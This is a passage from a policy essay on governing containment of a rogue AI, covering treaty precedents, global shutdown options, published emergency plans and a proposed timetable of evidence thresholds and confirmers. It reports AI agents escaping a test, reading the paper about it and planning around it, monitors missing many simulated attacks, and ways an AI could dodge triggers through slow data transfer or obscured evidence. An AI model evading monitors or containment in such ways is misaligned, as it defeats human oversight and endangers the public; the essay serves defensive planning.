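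To reduce abuse, Schaller wants governments to agree on a procedure, as they did for oil spills. In 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground in international waters off Cornwall. After other attempts to contain the oil failed, Britain bombed the ship to burn what was left on board, and neither the owner nor any other government protested. A 1969 convention then set rules for such emergencies. A coastal state must consult the other states affected, notify those whose interests are at stake and keep its measures proportionate. In extreme urgency it can act before consulting. It can also seek advice from independent experts on a list kept for the purpose, and it owes compensation for damage beyond what was reasonably necessary.

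An equivalent for rogue AI would be valuable, especially its list of experts, but governments would find it harder to accept. Anyone can see a stranded tanker, and the convention covers ships on the high seas, whereas a data centre is on another state's territory and may hold that state's secrets. Schaller concedes that a binding treaty would take a long time and suggests starting with a voluntary code of conduct.

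A separate objection is that a government asking others to trust its account of an attack may refuse to show them the evidence. When the FBI blamed North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, it said it could not share everything because it had to protect its sources, and many security experts were unconvinced. Britain's attorney general said in 2018 that international law does not oblige a state to publish the evidence behind an attribution.

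This objection is stronger against countermeasures than against necessity. Proving that a foreign government ordered an attack may require intercepted messages or an informant, while showing that a particular data centre is the source of an attack on hospitals mostly requires addresses, times and extracts from the victims' logs. Those records reveal far less about a country's spies. The attacked government can also send them to the host privately, and the host can then inspect the machines and provide confirmation that no outsider could.

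The host may be lying or may be behind the attack, in which case sending it the evidence could give the attacker time to move. Participants in one run of the Robot Insurgency exercise warned that an AI that had spread so widely would probably have compromised ordinary telecommunications. A short deadline and a secure channel set up in advance would reduce both risks. A government that has sent its evidence and received no useful answer can also show more easily that it had no other option.

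### Measures that would affect the whole world

Some measures would affect every country at once. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice. Vermeer, who also worked on RAND's exercise, found none of them reliable, even assuming that officials had already established that a rogue AI was spreading around the world and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat.

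The most destructive option is detonating nuclear weapons high above the Earth to produce electromagnetic pulses. Each explosion would create a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take roughly 150 explosions. Ordinary buildings would shield many of the computers inside them, but the pulses could still wreck the power grids that people need to fight back. Other nuclear states might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

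An internet shutdown is difficult for different reasons. The largest networks could withdraw the routes that direct traffic between them, but most of those networks are probably outside the United States. The government might have a better chance with the root servers of the domain name system, which helps translate website names into numerical addresses, because nine of the 12 root server operators are headquartered in the country. But stored copies of the address records would keep many lookups working for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the internet would mean disabling more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, plus private links and satellites. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it without using the internet.

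Vermeer thought specialised AI tools might work better, either by competing with the rogue AI for computing power or by hunting it down. But such tools are speculative, and one independent enough to beat a rogue AI might itself be hard to control.

The less likely an action is to work, the more evidence is needed to justify it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a global shutdown costs $10 trillion whether or not the AI is rogue, and that a rogue AI would do $100 trillion of damage. If the shutdown were certain to prevent all the damage, using it against a rogue AI would gain $90 trillion after costs. The threshold for acting would then be a 10 / (10 + 90), or 10%, probability that the AI is rogue. If the shutdown had a one in five chance of working, it would avert $20 trillion of damage on average, so the net gain would fall to $10 trillion and the threshold would rise to 50%. With a one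 in ten chance, it would avert $10 trillion on average, which only equals its cost, so it would not be worthwhile even if the AI were certain to be rogue.

Vermeer suggests that cutting power to a group of data centres or a region would probably be a better choice when responders can identify specific targets. He also concludes that governments would have more options if they coordinated before a crisis, which is the purpose of joint response plans.

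## Plans that authorise containment in advance and confirm it within hours

A pre-authorised measure is a containment measure approved in advance, so that staff can use it without further permission once stated conditions are met. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) urged the US government to write and rehearse plans for particular AI emergencies, with "triggers" for starting them. Researchers, companies and governments have since published several plans. Most go into more detail about what to do than about how much evidence to require or how soon someone must check it.

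### Who decides, and on what evidence, in the published plans

In a 2025 RAND report, Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for an emergency response, and they leave most of the work of setting them to others. They want AI developers to write and rehearse escalation protocols, and governments to agree with developers on criteria for detecting a loss of control. In practice the developer would probably decide first, because it does most of the monitoring. The government would learn of an incident through mandatory reports or whistleblowers. The report calls for "rapid and flexible" containment measures, but none of its main recommendations sets a deadline for confirming the suspicion behind a measure.

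China's emergency law for disasters such as earthquakes and epidemics divides the response into four phases. In September 2025, a national standards committee applied the same phases to generative AI in guidelines that also grade incidents into four levels of severity. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2025 as *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*) suggests what to do in each phase.

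1. In prevention and preparedness, developers commit to stricter safeguards for each level of dangerous capability and set up channels to the authorities.
2. In monitoring and early warning, developers keep testing their models, while the authorities and computing companies watch for signs that a rogue AI is copying itself.
3. In response and rescue, the developer suspends or restricts the model, and computing companies cut off the hardware it would need to spread.
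4. In recovery and reconstruction, everyone involved investigates without assigning blame and updates the plans, which leads back to the first phase.

In the third phase, whichever company controls the model or the hardware makes the decision. The plan's thresholds concern what a model can do in a test, such as helping to build a biological weapon. Test results are good evidence for deciding how closely to guard the model, but they don't show whether it has escaped. The third phase has no evidence threshold of its own and no deadline for confirmation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a company in trouble could call on outside experts vetted in advance to repair the model or advise on the response, but they don't suggest using those experts to check the suspicion. They are open about their priorities, comparing their interest to fire-resistant buildings rather than fire escapes.

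Their paper also describes a case with a very low threshold for acting. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread quickly through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026. A state-backed industry alliance then told organisations to shut down and fix any risks "as soon as they are discovered". An organisation following that advice would act before confirming the risk, and might never confirm it.

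Gruetzemacher sorts containment into three classes. Class 0 covers anything up to the disruption of a single data centre. Class 1 includes shutting down cloud regions, networks or fleets of robots, and Class 2 is a widespread shutdown of power and other critical infrastructure. Against an adversarial AI, each step up needs approval from a more senior official. The automatic circuit breakers he describes for accidents need no approval when they trip.

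He proposes that the threshold for each class of containment should be roughly proportional to the damage it would do. Like the threshold formula, this makes more damaging measures harder to justify. But he compares that damage with what the incident has done so far, whereas the formula uses the harm still to come and the probability that the suspicion is true. Read literally, his proposal would have a government impose a regional cut-off costing $2 billion only after a rogue AI had done about $2 billion of damage. His plan also has no deadline for confirmation.

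OpenAI has a pre-authorised measure with a deadline in use, its 30-minute rule for severe alerts. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a likely violation of a critical security boundary triggers the rule. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitors finding something worrying, so a pause should come within about an hour unless staff can show that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it watches. OpenAI's own employees make the decision and check it, and the rule protects outsiders only if those employees follow it.

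OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that can automatically block a request from a customer's agent. The customer should then stop the agent's further actions, keep the records and have the person responsible compare what the agent did with its assigned work. This relies on the customer to confirm that containment was justified, which is reasonable when an agent has gone wrong by accident but useless when the customer is the attacker.

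Governments are at an earlier stage, with two US proposals for emergency powers, neither of which is law. California released recommendations on 18 November, summarised in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Companies would have to develop verified shutdown procedures, and the state could order an immediate shutdown "in an emergency". A day later, three members of the US House of Representatives outlined a SAFE AI Act with emergency authority over models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". In *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, Bureau of AI objects that whether either phrase applies is a matter of judgement, and that the published summaries do not specify what evidence would be enough.

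No carrier appears to have published a comparable plan. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has issued a playbook with industry partners for voluntarily sharing information about AI incidents. A carrier could receive a warning that way, but it would still have to decide for itself whether to block the traffic.

### A timetable for the invented cloud company

The illustrative timetable below is for the cloud company whose engineer received an alert at two in the morning. It uses the same invented figures.

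| Time | Measure | Evidence required | Who decides | If the evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | Isolate one account | Two independent signals | The engineer on duty | The company has only its ordinary contract powers |
| By hour 6 | Keep the account isolated | Specific facts that point to harmful activity by the account's machines | A named confirmer from outside the company | The isolation lapses |
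| By hour 24 | Cut off the region | Findings that the activity has spread, that nobody responsible can stop it and that milder measures will not work | A minister | The region stays connected |

The rule for hour 0 is stricter than the threshold formula requires. When the first detector flags an alert, the probability of a rogue AI is 1.9%, which is enough to justify isolating one customer. But if the company gets 500,000 alerts a year, that detector flags 5,094 of them, and a confirmer would have to examine 14 a day. Suppose the separate network equipment detects a large outflow of data in 90% of the true cases and 1.8% of the others. Requiring both signals leaves about 175 cases a year, or one every two days, and roughly half of them involve a rogue AI. However, about 10 of the 95 true cases the detector flagged no longer qualify. The company could still isolate those customers under its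 contract, at its own risk.

The law could encourage companies to follow the timetable by protecting those that do from lawsuits. Customers whose machines they isolate by mistake could claim compensation from a fund that cloud companies pay into. Isolated machines should keep running where possible, cut off from everything except the investigators, because switching them off would destroy some of the evidence the confirmer needs.

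The company has to name its confirmers before any incident. They could be embedded evaluators or government engineers who take turns on duty, but they should not work for the cloud company, the customer or the developer of the model. By hour 6, the confirmer has to support only the claim of harm, not the claims about autonomy and human control.

A regional cut-off affects thousands of people who have no connection to the suspect account, so a minister who has to answer for the decision must make it. The minister can act before hour 24 if the findings are ready. After hour 24, the company can keep the suspect account isolated only under its contract or with a court order. A cloud company could adopt the first two steps through its contracts now, but the third would need legislation.

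### What each step must record

At hour 0, the engineer records both signals, their times and the systems they came from, so that a reviewer can check whether the signals were independent. She also records what she disconnected and how to reconnect it.

The confirmer records what they examined, who supplied it and whether the suspect system could have altered it. They must also state which claim their finding supports. If they write only "confirmed", a minister or a newspaper may say that experts have confirmed a rogue AI, when the confirmer found only that a server was sending out stolen files.

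For the regional measure, the minister's record should answer the questions in *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026): where the incident is coming from, what is the least disruptive action that will stop it, who has technical control of that action, how officials can reach them, and how anyone will verify that it worked. The record should also keep the experts' estimate of the probability separate from the minister's view of the harms, and state when the order expires.

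Companies should keep records of lapsed measures as carefully as records of confirmed ones. After examining a year of cases, they could begin to estimate the missing base rate and use it to correct their thresholds.

### The case for deciding in advance

Agreeing on triggers in advance saves time during an incident. In RAND's European exercises, officials without clear triggers spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They listed thresholds agreed in advance among their priorities. Chatham House, a London research institute, expects a completely improvised response to an international crisis to take too long, and recommends that institutions keep ready-made commitments for particular situations.

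Deciding in advance is also fairer. People who write a rule before an incident do not know whose account it will affect, so they have less opportunity to favour a friend or punish an opponent. A rule that specifies both the trigger and the measure also leaves officials less discretion to abuse. Publishing such a rule beforehand would have helped the government answer suspicions about its motives for the June order against Anthropic.

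Customers can read the terms before they sign and go elsewhere if they object, but their consent covers only their own machines. Patients at a hospital that uses the same region have not agreed to anything, which is a good reason to pre-authorise isolating an account but not cutting off the region.

When a measure lapses automatically, those who want it to continue must act to extend it. The June order was open-ended and did not require this. Under the timetable, an innocent customer gets its service back if the confirmer does nothing.

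A company can withdraw a commitment it made in advance, even when there is no emergency. Zhang and colleagues note that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing the difficulty of acting when others do not. They see this as a reason to put such commitments into binding rules. The same reasoning applies to cloud companies, because one could delete the timetable from its contracts after a single expensive mistake.

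### Whether anyone can confirm a suspicion in six hours

A six-hour deadline is more realistic than it might seem from the nine days that OpenAI and Hugging Face took to identify the agents behind the July intrusion. For most of that time nobody at OpenAI was looking, and the two companies had to work out who was responsible. The confirmer at hour 6 starts with a known account and only needs to find out what its machines are doing.

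People can sometimes answer that narrower question within hours. OpenAI's responders traced the port-sweep alert of 27 June to the test agents the same day, but failed to act on what they found. A deadline for confirmation would not have prevented that failure, though a rule about what to do next might have.

The narrower claim might also have been enough to interrupt the attack on Hugging Face. The agents' base was a program run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. If Modal had received two good signals, a confirmer there could have seen that the program was attacking another company, even without knowing that the intruder was an AI or that it was OpenAI's. Isolating the program would have taken away the agents' base and preserved the records on it. The customer would have lost the service for a while, but probably wouldn't have wanted it to keep running while compromised. The agents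 might have found another base, since they were already using many short-lived machines.

Confirming a narrower claim is a good answer to the objection when the measure is isolating one account, because evidence of harm justifies that step whoever is responsible. The same evidence doesn't justify a regional cut-off, which makes sense only if something has spread that nobody responsible can stop. In July, no outsider could have established that within a day. A minister at hour 24 will often have to act on a probability or not act at all. The timetable can make that decision more orderly, but confirming harm doesn't establish that a rogue AI is loose.

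### Lenient confirmers, gamed triggers and lasting damage

Confirmers may approve almost every isolation, because they will be blamed for a disaster if they release a rogue AI, but few people will notice if they keep an innocent customer offline for another day. Suppose that half of the isolated accounts are doing harm. If the confirmer approves 95% of those isolations and 80% of the others, an approved isolation is only 54% likely to be justified, up from 50% before the check. If the confirmer approves only 10% of the others, the likelihood is 90%.

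Letting the measure lapse if the confirmer doesn't respond helps a little, because approval then takes some effort. A better remedy is to slip invented cases into the confirmer's work, including harmless ones that look alarming, and publish how many the confirmer gets right. Airports test X-ray screeners similarly, by adding images of fake weapons to scans of real bags.

Published triggers create a different problem, because an AI agent can read them too. The agents in the July attack had read the paper describing their test and planned accordingly. Detectors also miss a lot even when agents lack this kind of information. According to Axios, Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on 40 simulated attacks. Half of the attacks were never caught, and only eight were caught every time. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on a model's written reasoning, but according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused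 AI training for two weeks* (2026), research by Anthropic and others has found that such reasoning does not always reflect the model's real motives.

A company can reduce this problem by publishing what it looks for and what it will do, while keeping the detectors' settings secret. It can also choose triggers that a rogue AI would find hard to avoid, such as the large data transfer needed to copy a large model to another site. The AI could send the data slowly to stay below a limit, but that would give responders more time. Any timetable may still be too slow for some agents, which Colgan and colleagues warn may be able to move to other machines faster than anyone can detect them and issue an order. Only the step at hour 0 has much chance against such an agent.

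Someone could also set off the trigger to harm a customer, and do it again each time the isolation lapsed. The timetable should therefore require the confirmer's agreement before the engineer isolates the same account again on the same kind of evidence.

The objection about lasting damage is harder to answer, since a hospital patient can die if the network is down for six hours. Customers that run essential services could register in advance for a milder measure that blocks new connections but leaves a short list of vital ones open. Exempting these customers altogether would be a mistake, because a rogue AI or a criminal would then try to steal their accounts. More precise tools already exist, such as a product from the software company MuleSoft that, according to Axios, can halt a single request, session or agent before an operator stops a whole company's account.

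Financial compensation can cover most of the other losses. With the invented figures, about 90 mistaken isolations a year would cost customers $18 million in total, and correct isolations would avert about $1.7 billion of harm. The compensation fund would need about 1% of that $1.7 billion.

### Who bears the burden of proof at the deadline

At hour 6, the confirmer may be unable to tell whether the machines are doing harm. Existing rules resolve this doubt in opposite ways. If a judge does not approve an emergency wiretap, officials must stop listening, so the burden of proof is on those who want the wiretap. OpenAI's 30-minute rule puts the burden on those who want the activity to continue. Anthropic made a similar choice when it launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. According to Zhang and colleagues, the company turned on stricter protections because it could not clearly rule out that the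 model had reached a dangerous level of capability.

These rules are easier to reconcile if one considers who has the evidence and who is harmed by a mistake. OpenAI holds nearly all of the evidence about its own tests and bears most of the burden of pausing them, so it is fair to make its staff prove that an alarm is false. A cloud customer has some of the evidence about its own machines, but the other customers in the region have none and could not prove anything about a stranger's account even with unlimited time.

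A company that isolates one account should still bear the burden of justifying it, but should not have to prove much. The formula supports isolation at a probability of about 1%, so requiring the confirmer to find that harm was more likely than not would release many dangerous systems. The timetable therefore requires only specific facts that point to harm, which is close to the legal standard of reasonable suspicion. If a confirmer with full access cannot name one such fact after six hours, the suspicion is much weaker and the isolation should lapse.

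The rule needs an exception for evidence that has gone missing. If doubt always ended the isolation, a system capable of the deception that Colgan and colleagues describe could get out by keeping the evidence unclear for six hours. Altered logs, or an operator who does not answer, should therefore count as evidence of harm. The customer then has the burden of proof, and can usually meet it by explaining what the machines were doing.

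Some restrictions can also stay in place after containment lapses. Gruetzemacher suggests that systems should restart in a restricted "safe mode" until someone has verified that the threat is gone. A cloud company could restore a customer's service but limit its outgoing traffic and watch it closely for a few more days, which would disrupt the customer much less than isolation.

The burden of proof should stay on the government for as long as a regional cut-off lasts. If its experts cannot agree that the probability of a rogue AI is above the threshold fixed in advance, the minister should leave the region connected, or reconnect it. That will sometimes leave a rogue AI running. But if the burden were reversed, a frightened government could keep hospitals and thousands of businesses offline until somebody proved that no rogue AI was running on any of the region's machines, which nobody could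 do within days.
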